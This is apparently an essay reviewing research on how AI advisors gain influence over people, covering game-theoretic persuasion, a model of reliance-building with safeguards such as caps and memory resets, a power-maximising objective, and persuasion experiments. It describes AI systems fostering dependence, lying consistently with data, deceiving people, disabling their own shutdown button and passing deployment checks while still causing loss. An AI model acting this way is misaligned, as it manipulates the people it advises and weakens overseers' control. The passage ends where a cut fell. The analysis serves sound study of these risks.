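The two results differ because the prosecutor has *commitment*. He chooses the investigation before he knows what it will find, and he can't change the outcome. If he could simply announce "guilty", he would always do so, and the judge would ignore him.

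Another of Wolitzky's examples, from Lipnowski and Ravid, shows how much a speaker can gain by talking and by committing to a reporting rule. A listener can refuse, accept plan 1 or accept plan 2. The speaker values these outcomes at 0, 1 and 2 respectively, regardless of which plan is right for the listener. Each plan is equally likely to be the right one, and the listener accepts a plan only when at least 75% sure of it. A speaker that says nothing gets 0, one that can only talk gets at most 1 on average, and one that can commit to a reporting rule can average 5/3.

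Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model fits a deployed language model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap talk, because the language model writes its message after seeing the facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the developer as committing to a way of answering by fixing the language model's weights and deploying it.

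Fixed weights resemble the prosecutor's choice of investigation if the developer selected them for their average effect on users. But the judge also knows how the investigation works, and nobody can determine a model's reporting rule from its weights. At best, users can estimate the rule from many past answers whose results they have seen. The model can describe its own rule, as the persuading models do in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), but that description is also cheap talk unless something makes the model follow it.

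Commitment matters less when the advisor presents evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes stay the same if the speaker may hide results, as long as the results it shows are verifiable and the listener knows which investigation it chose. A suspicious director who asks for evidence instead of advice is therefore in the prosecutor model rather than the cheap-talk model. The evidence could be a pilot run by the company's own staff or figures from the company's accounts. The director doesn't have to take the advisor's word for anything, but the advisor still has influence because it chooses what to measure.

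*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much such a director can learn. A person guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible and commits to the reporting rule that best achieves this. The paper proves that the AI's information removes at most half of the errors the person would make alone. A person who would get six out of ten questions right alone therefore gets at most eight right on average, and still only six if the questions are statistically independent.

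A suspicious listener never does worse on average by consulting the AI than by ignoring it, so a director who judges advice by the quality of each decision has no reason to stop consulting an advisor with a known agenda. If the advisor's growing role in the company is harmful, the harm must be something other than worse decisions on average.

### Readers who don't correct for the bias

All of these results assume a listener who draws the right conclusion from each message. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the advisor in a game like the budget example, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models stated the true value plus their bias instead of giving vague ranges, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. On a scale where 1 means a message reveals everything, the messages of seven of the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 when the bias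 was above zero, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium.

This apparent honesty may reflect the choice of listener, a statistical program that had learned each model's habits and could subtract the bias. The paper points out that vagueness would only have lowered the models' scores against such a listener. A director who takes "true value plus bias" at face value spends exactly what the advisor wants. The four models with extended reasoning could also produce the theory's ranges when told how many there should be, the best of them in 84% to 99% of messages. The other four never did. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the stronger models would do when vagueness benefits them.

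### When misalignment seems unlikely

The argument that a distrusted advisor has no influence applies only when the director distrusts it. Most users don't know what goals, if any, their advisor has, and they have decent grounds for thinking it harmless.

In the earlier yes-or-no decision, 30% of plans are good and the advisor can only talk. Suppose the advisor is either honest and recommends only the good plans, or an influence-seeker that recommends all of them, and let q be the probability the director assigns to an influence-seeker. Out of 100 plans, the director expects recommendations for 30 good ones and 70q bad ones, so a recommended plan is more likely good than bad as long as q is below 3/7, or about 43%. At q = 10%, the probability that a recommended plan is good is 30/37, or about 81%, and the director is right to approve it.

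An influence-seeker then gets all of its plans approved, compared with 60% for the prosecutor and none for a known influence-seeker. This doesn't break the p/t limit, which applies to the average over all the advisors the director might be facing. Honest advisors make recommendations worth following, so the director also follows those of a dishonest advisor that looks the same. A sensible director will trust each influence-seeker more firmly when influence-seekers are rarer.

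Checking the advice against known facts may not expose an influence-seeking AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that works for 40% of patients. An AI receives a new attribute that splits the patients into two groups, one with 40% of them and the other with 60%, and must report the treatment's success rate in each. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A misaligned AI can report a success rate of zero in the smaller group and two thirds in the larger. These rates still average to 40% across all patients, so nobody can detect the lie from the existing data, and the doctors treat the larger group instead of the smaller one.

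If the doctors gain a point for each patient they treat correctly and lose a point for each they treat wrongly, listening to the AI gains them 0.4 points per patient when it tells the truth and loses them 0.6 when it lies. Ignoring it leaves them at 0. On these numbers, they should listen as long as they think the probability of misalignment is below 40%.

As a defence, Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out only 1% of patients, the AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%, because no lie consistent with the data could make the other 99% look worth treating. The protection is weaker when a decision looks evenly balanced, which is when people are most likely to want advice. If half the patients need treatment, the AI can get either group treated by telling a lie consistent with the data.

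A suspicious listener can also check one system's advice by asking a rival system. Collina and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a user who consults several misaligned advisors can do as well as with one perfectly aligned advisor, provided that some weighted average of the advisors' goals is close to the user's own. In their example, each medical model favours the drugs of the company behind it, and the biases cancel out. A bias that all the advisors share, such as a preference for more reliance on AI advice, would not cancel out, because every weighted average of their goals would contain it too.

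### Credibility earned and spent

A director who starts out suspicious can also be won over. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his account, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

In the example above, suppose the director puts q at 50%, too high to approve any plan. The advisor first answers routine questions that the director can check. The director assumes an honest advisor would get them all right and an influence-seeker would slant half its answers. One correct answer lowers q to 1/3, which is already below 3/7, and three lower it to 1/9. An influence-seeker that answers the routine questions correctly therefore gets its plan approved.

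The director's assumption about slanted answers is wrong. If every influence-seeker would answer routine questions correctly, a clean record is no evidence of good motives, and q should stay at 50%. To learn about motives, the director would have to check questions where an influence-seeker would lose something by answering honestly. Those tend to be the questions where a wrong answer would do a lot of damage.

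Reputation restrains the advisor for a while. Suppose the director's trust is worth 1 per quarter to an influence-seeker, and a betrayal brings a single gain of G, after which the director never listens again. At γ = 0.9, staying honest is worth 10 in total, so betrayal is worthwhile only if G is above 10. Such an advisor might give the director years of good advice, and Sobel uses this kind of incentive to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But the restraint fails when a large enough decision comes along, or when the advisor expects to be replaced soon and has little future trust to lose. It also fails if the director can't tell bad advice from bad luck, because the advisor then loses little by a betrayal.

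### Advice too complex to correct

In the budget example, the director could correct for a known bias because a single number described everything the advisor knew. A director who learned that the advisor's ideal was $350,000 would know that their own was $300,000. But when choosing among 400 suppliers, the director may know that the advisor favors suppliers whose systems feed it more data and still have no idea which supplier they would choose if they knew what the advisor knows.

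In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied expert advice when there are many possible actions and there is much the listener doesn't know. They found an equilibrium in which the outcome is the one the expert would choose with full authority over the decision. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, outcomes are instead inefficient and favour the listener.

This is only one equilibrium. As in any cheap-talk game, there is another in which the director ignores everything the advisor says. The director will also follow a recommendation only if it seems better than their own best guess, so the advisor can pursue its own interest only until the director's loss outweighs the value of the advisor's knowledge. This limit is tight when the advisor knows slightly more than the director, and it loosens as the gap in knowledge grows. If the gap is wide enough, a director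 who completely understands the advisor's agenda may still do best by following every recommendation.

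## Reliance as a resource the advisor can build

In game theory, listeners follow advice when they have worked out that it is worth following, but few people do this with an advisor they consult every day. The director may follow this morning's memo mainly because following the last fifty went well. Oberman treats this habit as a quantity that the advisor's messages can raise, and examines when an advisor gains by raising it and which safeguards limit what the person loses.

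### Two equations

Time runs in rounds, with one message and one decision in each. The first equation is the mixture of two courses of events, now with a compliance rate that can change from round to round:

x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t)

Here x_t is the state of the person's affairs in round t, and m_t is the advisor's message. T₀ gives the probabilities of the next state if the person acts on their own, and D gives them if the person follows the message. The sign ~ means the next state is drawn using the probabilities on the right.

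The second equation describes how reliance changes:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t)

δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round. η(m_t) is how strongly the message builds reliance, which is zero for a neutral message and higher for one that flatters the reader or makes them feel dependent. The factor (1 − ε_t) is the part of the person's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so the same message achieves less when reliance is already high.

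Suppose the director follows 20% of the advice, reliance fades by 5% a round (δ = 0.05), and the advisor sends a message with η = 0.1. The next compliance rate is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the advisor sends such a message every round, the rate approaches η/(η + δ), which is two thirds here. If reliance never fades, the rate approaches 1.

### What a person can still guarantee

To say what the person loses, Oberman needs a measure of their power. Averaging over random goals, as Turner and colleagues did, would bring in the assumption that critics of their theorems attack most. Oberman instead takes one goal at a time and asks how much of it the person can secure whatever the advisor writes:

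W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u

The utility function u scores each combination of state and action between 0 and 1, and V_u is the total discounted score. The person's plan is π, and the advisor's rule for choosing messages is σ. W_u is therefore the highest V_u that a plan can guarantee, whatever rule the advisor uses. The plan may depend on everything that has happened so far except what the messages say. The calculation holds ε fixed.

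The person's power is the list of these guarantees, one for each possible u. They lose power when some guarantees fall and none rise. This definition needs no probability distribution over goals, because the comparison must hold for each goal separately. The tradeoff is that Oberman makes no claim about how common influence-seeking is among possible goals.

In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task, worth 1 to them, and an easy one, worth 0. Without an advisor, they would always choose the hard task. If an advisor keeps recommending the easy task and the person follows that advice in a fraction ε of rounds, the person can guarantee 1 − ε per round on average, or 0.7 when ε is 0.3.

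If a kind advisor always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 every round but is still guaranteed only 0.7, because they couldn't resist if the recommendations changed. Oberman takes this standard from the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. By this demanding standard, a patient who always follows a good doctor's instructions has lost power, though most people would call that a sensible use of a doctor. The standard seems about right for an advisor whose goals nobody can inspect.

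### How much control reliance costs

Oberman proves that a higher compliance rate never raises any of the guarantees. The proof uses reasoning similar to the argument about the two directors who follow 40% and 80% of the advice. An advisor with more influence can imitate one with less, so it can do at least as much damage.

The imitation works only if the advisor can recommend anything the person might do, with the same consequences as if they had done it unprompted. Oberman calls this assumption *echo*. Suppose an advisor does better when the person chooses A, but it can only say "do B". More compliance then makes the advisor worse off. Echo is realistic for a language model, which can write almost any text. It fails for a pocket calculator that can display only the correct dose of a drug. A nurse who follows the calculator more often can guarantee her patients better treatment, so the result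 does not apply to very narrow advisors.

There is also a limit on how much the person can lose. Compared with having no advisor, no guarantee falls by more than

ε/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the largest possible total score is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the person follows one message in a thousand, the limit on their loss is 0.001/(1 − γ)² = 10, a tenth of that maximum. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the advisor can interfere in every round and a single bad decision can spoil every later round.

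A company that can go bankrupt comes close to this limit. Suppose the company earns 1 per round while it is solvent and nothing once it is bankrupt, and the advisor's message leads to bankruptcy whenever the director follows it. At ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 9 out of 100. At ε = 0.01, it is about 50, while the formula gives a limit of 100, which rules nothing out. In the example of the hard and easy tasks, where a bad round has no lasting effect, the loss at a compliance rate of 0.001 is at most 0.1 out of 100. The damage that a little compliance can do therefore depends mostly on whether the decisions can be reversed.

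### When building reliance pays

None of this gives the advisor a reason to want reliance. For that, Oberman supposes that the advisor's reward is the approval the user gives each message:

approval = q(m) + αε

q(m) is what the content of the message earns. The term αε is extra approval that comes from reliance itself, on the assumption that people who already defer to an advisor question the same answer less and rate it higher. In each round the advisor either gives its best answer, which doesn't affect reliance except by letting it fade, or sends a message that builds reliance. The second kind is slightly less useful and earns c less approval.

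Building reliance is therefore an investment, and its return is easy to calculate. A message that costs c now raises the next compliance rate by η(1 − ε). This adds αη(1 − ε) to the next round's approval, and the addition shrinks by the factor (1 − δ) in each later round. Discounted to the present, the total is

γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

For a person who doesn't yet rely on the advisor at all, this exceeds c exactly when γ is above

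γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An advisor less patient than γ* never builds reliance. A more patient one does, up to the point where so little independent behaviour is left that another message no longer pays for itself. If reliance doesn't fade, that point is

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

Oberman's main numerical example has α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading, so γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An advisor with γ = 0.9 always gives its best answer. At γ = 0.95, the advisor sends the first reliance-building message because it gives up 0.1 now and gains 0.19 later. The gain shrinks a little with each message. It is just over 0.1 for the 64th and would be just under 0.1 for the 65th, so the advisor spends 64 rounds building reliance to about 0.47 and gives its best answers from then on. At γ = 0.99, it would continue building reliance to about 0.90.

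An inspector who arrived in round 100 would find nothing wrong with the advisor's messages, even though the advisor's influence would be at its highest and, in this example, would stay there. Oberman compares the pattern to firms that win customers with low prices, then raise prices once it is costly for those customers to switch.

The advisor here has no plan for using its influence. It earns approval whether or not the person does the hard task, and the person loses out only because the advisor's messages happen to recommend the easy one. Its goal is still outcome-directed, because its messages can change how much approval it receives next month. An ordinary commercial aim is enough to make influence useful to the system, even without a grander purpose.

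Fading weakens the incentive to build reliance. If reliance fades by 5% a round and the other numbers stay the same, γ* rises to about 0.952, and the advisor with γ = 0.95 never starts building. At 10% a round, γ* reaches 1 and no advisor starts, however patient. The pattern of building first and then stopping also depends on reliance not fading. For the case with fading, Oberman has only computed examples. In some of them the advisor keeps building reliance forever, and in others it alternates between building reliance and letting it decline.

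Oberman concludes that the same reward can produce a harmless advisor in short conversations and an influence-seeking one in long relationships, so testing a model's dispositions without considering how people will use it misses half of the problem. This seems right but incomplete, because γ describes what the advisor optimises for, and a long relationship doesn't raise γ unless something, probably the advisor's training, rewards it for approval in later rounds. A model that learned only from ratings of single replies has a γ of zero, even if its users talk to it for years.

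### Three safeguards

Oberman divides the person's loss at any time into two parts. The first is harm already done, such as when a company has permanently dropped a good supplier. The second is the guarantee the person has lost from then on, because more of their behaviour now follows the advice. Oberman then subtracts any help the advisor actually gives beyond the worst case. A safeguard that limits one part of the loss may not limit the other.

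**A check at deployment.** A company might measure the compliance rate before release, find it low, and test whether any single message could push a person further from their own course than the compliance rate allows. Every message will pass this test, at release and afterwards, because a message changes what happens only when the person complies, so it can't shift the probabilities by more than the current compliance rate, ε_t. But ε_t can rise. For any certified starting level below 1, and any limit on the loss short of losing everything, Oberman constructs an advisor patient enough to pass the check throughout and still cause a loss above the limit.

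This result comes partly from the definition, because the test compares later messages with the current compliance rate instead of the certified one. A reviewer who kept the original limit and blocked any message that would push the person past it would prevent the advisor from using most of its new influence. But this reviewer would still pass messages that build reliance while recommending what the person already planned. The reviewer would also have to know what the person would have done alone, which is much harder to find out after a year of daily advice than on the first day.

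A cap on influence keeps the compliance rate at or below a fixed level however the relationship develops. For example, the director could draw lots each morning and leave the memo unopened on nine days out of ten. The compliance rate then can't exceed 10%, however persuasive the memos are. With a cap of ε̄, the second part of the loss never exceeds ε̄/(1 − γ)². If the person follows their own best plan whenever they aren't following advice, their total loss, valued on the day of deployment, also stays within that bound.

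This guarantee is weak over a long relationship. At γ = 0.99, the formula rules nothing out for a cap of 1% or more, and an advisor that people follow less than once in a hundred rounds is hardly worth consulting. The cap also doesn't undo harm already done. If the advisor keeps recommending a step that would bankrupt the company, a 5% cap leaves a 36% chance that the company is still solvent after 20 rounds and an 8% chance after 50, even though the cap holds in every round.

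A cap also leaves the advisor with a reason to build reliance, as long as there is room below it for at least one more effective message. Its main drawback is that it limits good advice as much as bad. A cap makes most sense for decisions where a mistake affects only one round, because the loss is then no larger than the cap, but those are also the decisions where people have least to fear from an advisor.

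**A memory reset.** A reset ends the relationship every τ rounds and returns reliance to its starting level. It works on the advisor's incentive, because an investment in reliance has less time to pay off. In the main example with γ = 0.95, a reliance-building message in the first round of a 15-round session costs 0.1 and returns about 0.097. In a 16-round session it returns about 0.102. The optimal advisor therefore never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. The general formula for the longest safe session is

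τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

which gives about 15.6 here.

The difference between a 15-round and a 16-round session is small. In a 16-round session, the optimal advisor sends one reliance-building message, in the first round, and the compliance rate reaches 1%. In a 30-round session, it would send 12 and the rate would reach about 11%. A company that set the limit slightly too high would therefore lose little. This favours resets, since nobody knows the true values of α, c and η.

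A reset doesn't limit influence within a session. If each message could build reliance at a rate of 0.2, a 15-round session could take someone from complete independence to a compliance rate of about 96%. Someone who arrives already following 60% of the advice gives the advisor that influence from the first message. Like the cap, a reset doesn't undo past harm, so an advisor can steer a company a little further off course in every session.

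Reliance is a habit of the person, who still remembers earlier sessions after the model's memory is wiped. Returning reliance to its starting level might require a long break between sessions or a different advisor each time. The result about incentives doesn't depend on this reset. If training counts only the approval earned within the current session, the advisor has no incentive to build reliance that outlasts it, so the 15-round limit is still enough.

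Commercial products, by contrast, are moving toward memory that persists across conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support it, usually, it seems, by placing stored facts about the user at the start of each new conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that such memory systems may increase sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. But people like not having to explain their company from scratch each time, and an advisor that remembers last year's mistakes can give better advice. A reset would give up these benefits, and a provider that adopted one alone would probably lose customers to those that didn't.

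### How far to trust the model

The advisor has no reason to build reliance if α, the extra approval that comes from reliance, is zero. The main example sets both α and the approval for the best answer to 1, so a completely reliant person gives that answer twice the approval that a completely independent person would. That seems high. With α = 0.1, γ* rises from 0.909 to 0.990, and the advisor with γ = 0.95 never builds reliance.

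Oberman assumes this effect but doesn't measure it. The nearest evidence is from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude conversations with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This fits the assumption, but the study compares ratings of different conversations, while α concerns how two people would rate the same answer. The effect could also go the other way if people who depend on an advisor are angrier when it lets them down.

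A second weakness is that the theorem about when building reliance is worthwhile assumes the best answer builds none, so an advisor has to give slightly worse answers to gain influence. But Oberman introduces the model with a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right. In that case the best answers also build reliance, so the cost c is zero or negative and the patience threshold disappears. An advisor with no interest in influence would acquire it anyway, and a reset that removed the incentive wouldn't stop reliance from growing within each session. This seems to me the more common way for people to come to depend on advice, and a harder one to prevent, since nobody wants to make the answers worse.

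The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. Oberman shows that a person who can take the messages into account can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so the limits on the loss still hold for them. Whether their guarantees also decline steadily as compliance rises is an open question. But real readers can misjudge what they read. A director who believes a false sales forecast and then makes their own plan has a compliance rate of zero, but the advisor has still steered them. The argument from incentives to influence is therefore incomplete, because the model omits both the protection people get from thinking for themselves and the deception they can still fall for.

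The model also leaves out changes in what people want. The loss index always uses the person's original goals. If the advisor gradually persuades the director to care about growth instead of a quiet life, the director may freely choose everything the advisor would have recommended, with no rise in ε. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a kind of cap for this case. It compares how a person's preferences are expected to develop with the system and under a baseline (for a pupil, this might be a human tutor). It then limits both the shift in any single step and the total shift over time. The baseline is hard to choose because nobody can observe what the director would have come to want without the advisor.

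Finally, Oberman treats the person's unaided ability as constant, while acknowledging that it declines with disuse. A director who hasn't read a balance sheet for three years is worse at it, even after a reset has returned the compliance rate to zero. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models reliance and skill together, and shows that AI help can improve performance at first but leave people worse off in the long run than if they had never used it. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine whether this happens. The loss can occur without any influence-seeking, and neither a cap on compliance nor a reset repairs it directly, though a cap would at least give people some practice.

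### An AI that maximises human power

Since a reward for approval can make an advisor erode people's power, one response is to reward it for increasing that power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design such an objective. The AI doesn't try to learn what a person wants. It considers many goals the person might have and estimates the probability V(g) that they would attain each goal g if they had it. The person's power, in bits, is

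W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals. A person who can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Four goals that the person could each attain only half the time add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is 0 bits.

When several people are affected, the objective gives the most weight to those with the least power. No number of extra options for someone who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. The AI also maximises the objective only "softly", meaning it usually picks the action that scores best but sometimes picks another, in case the objective leaves out something important.

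Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the map. The AI didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one human and one door, and the AI acts directly instead of giving advice. But some of the behaviour they derive in theory would suit an advisor well, such as limiting the number of options to avoid overwhelming the person and asking for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible instruction.

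The main difference from Oberman is that Heitzig and Potham use the AI's actual policy, whereas Oberman's guarantee assumes the most damaging messages the advisor could send. The successor paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keeps this choice and derives the measure from explicit axioms. If the AI will reliably help people do what they want, their dependence on it counts as power for them. In the example of the hard and easy tasks, suppose an advisor asks which task the person wants and always recommends that one. Even at a compliance rate of 1, the person loses no power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, because they can still attain either goal, though by Oberman's measure they can no longer guarantee either.

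An AI with this objective may therefore have a reason to keep people dependent. Suppose a director could carry out any of four plans with the advisor's constant help, or could learn to carry out three of them alone. Help gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits and teaching gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, so the AI prefers to help. Now suppose two of the four plans need the advisor, which has a 50% chance of being unavailable. The sum for constant help falls to 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which is about 1.32 bits, and the AI prefers to teach.

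Heitzig and Potham propose such a correction, in which the AI plans as if, at some small rate, it might stop working or become corrupted and start reducing people's power. Assuming possible corruption brings their measure closer to Oberman's worst case. How much reliance the AI then tolerates depends on the assumed rate, which its designers would have to choose. If they set it high enough, the AI might refuse to give help that people would be right to want.

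Even with good intentions built in, the objective leads to some familiar behaviour. In one example, an AI opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world. It gives the human the switches whose labels people can read and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay the next box. It ends up controlling more than the human does, without having sought to. In another example, two people each do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect if they expect the other to cooperate. The AI leads each to believe that the other will defect, so both cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance of getting what they want. With correct beliefs, one would have defected and succeeded for certain, while the other would have had a 1/3 chance. The deception raises their combined chances but leaves the person who would have defected worse off.

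Heitzig and Potham also ask what the AI would do if it could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. If it considers itself helpful enough, it may disable both. An advisor can't disable a button, but it can try to persuade its users not to cancel their subscription. An AI that maximises human power has the same general reason to keep its influence as an AI with any other outcome-directed goal. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that disabling the buttons is undesirable, since the AI does it only when doing so increases human power as the AI measures it. That is reassuring only to the extent that the AI's measure and its model of people are correct.

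*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes a more modest approach that avoids long-term planning about human power. It trains a coding assistant to write only text to which another language model assigns high probability, and to stop when the next step is no longer obvious. The assistant fills in the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. In Oberman's terms, its messages stay close to what the person would have done anyway, so they steer very little. They could still build reliance, because a programmer who has accepted many correct completions may stop reading new ones.

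## How far people follow AI advice in experiments

Oberman's model needs a compliance rate, and an experiment can measure one. Suppose a person would choose option A with probability p on their own, and an advisor recommends A or B on the toss of a coin. If the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise takes their own course, the probability that they choose A is

- when the advisor recommends A: ε + (1 − ε)p
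- when the advisor recommends B: (1 − ε)p

The difference between the two is ε for any value of p, so as long as the recommendation is chosen at random, the experimenter doesn't have to know what people would have done without it.

Many experiments on AI advice measure people's opinions, some measure their choices in imagined situations, and a few measure what they do with real money. A power-seeking advisor needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that, in earlier work, the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated.

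### An hour with a coding agent

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the coin-toss design. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes and effects, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In about an hour, each analyst estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommended either expanding the programme or ending it. The analysis required four choices about method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's success by its crop yield per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs, according to the blogger Stephen D. Turner in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026).

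A coin toss decided which option each analyst's agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. According to the summary in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and give way if the data clearly favoured the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's side on 86% of the methodological decisions, compared with 50% by chance. Switching the agent's side changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, so by the formula above ε was 0.72. In Oberman's main example, an advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 64 rounds building a compliance rate of 0.47. The analysts were well above that rate within an hour. Even when they had already taken a side, the agent's lean raised their chance of switching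 by 53 percentage points.

The effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). There were 50 recommendations to compare, rather than about 200 methodological decisions, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one twice as large. The effect was 23 points, also not significant, in a test of whether the agent's lean led analysts to recommend something that contradicted their own estimates.

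But the agent may have influenced the recommendation in another way. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation from the sides randomly assigned to the agent on the four earlier choices. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this holds up, the agent influenced the decision more by affecting how analysts measured success than by arguing for a conclusion. However, the gain was about ten recommendations out of 50, and they had not preregistered the test.

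There are several reasons not to expect a rate of 0.72 elsewhere. Both options were defensible, so an analyst lost little by going along with the agent, and no real farm depended on the answer. Claude Code also did more than advise. In the usual division of labour, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Overruling it can therefore mean asking for the work again, which takes more effort than ignoring a memo. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That matters little for an effect of 72 points but more for the borderline results.

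Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more their own work than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The study doesn't show whether the arguments convinced them or they simply went along. Either way, a manager who relied on interviews with these analysts would have badly underestimated the AI's influence on the report.

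### Opinions

Much larger experiments have measured opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with one of ten policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with someone or something trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, agreement rose as follows:

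| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

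The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

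The handicapped AI's replies were both shorter and slower, so the experiment doesn't show exactly which difference mattered. But the finding about accuracy counts against the hope that readers will correct for bad advice. Listeners in game-theory models can work out how much to trust a message, whereas these participants seem to have given wrong facts about as much weight as right ones.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve estimates from seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was about as persuasive as people. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't mean that the AI had no effect, because people can be persuasive themselves.

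The models were also much older. Five of the twelve estimates came from versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven were based on a single written message rather than a conversation. About three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The model, the format and the topic together explained most of this variation, but three factors can fit twelve data points fairly well by chance. Ten estimates measured attitudes, one intentions and only one behaviour.

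Talking to an AI can also change people's opinions of political candidates. In a 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, people talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to support one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that these conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that most of the effect came from relevant facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. Political ads usually have small effects, so an effect several times larger can still be modest, and people may not vote for the candidate they say they prefer after a conversation.

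Most of the effect on opinions also wears off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed a policy rated it again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still detectable, which suggests that people hadn't just been telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

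### Choices in imagined situations

In those conversations the persuader openly argued for a position. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an advisor with a hidden objective, which is closer to what worries people about advisory AI. Their 233 participants read about either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that didn't exist and products designed to make the buyer dependent on them. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

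Chance gave each participant one of three advisors. One had instructions to help, another had a covert objective, and another had a covert objective plus a set of psychological tactics from the research literature. The share of cases in which people moved to a harmful option was

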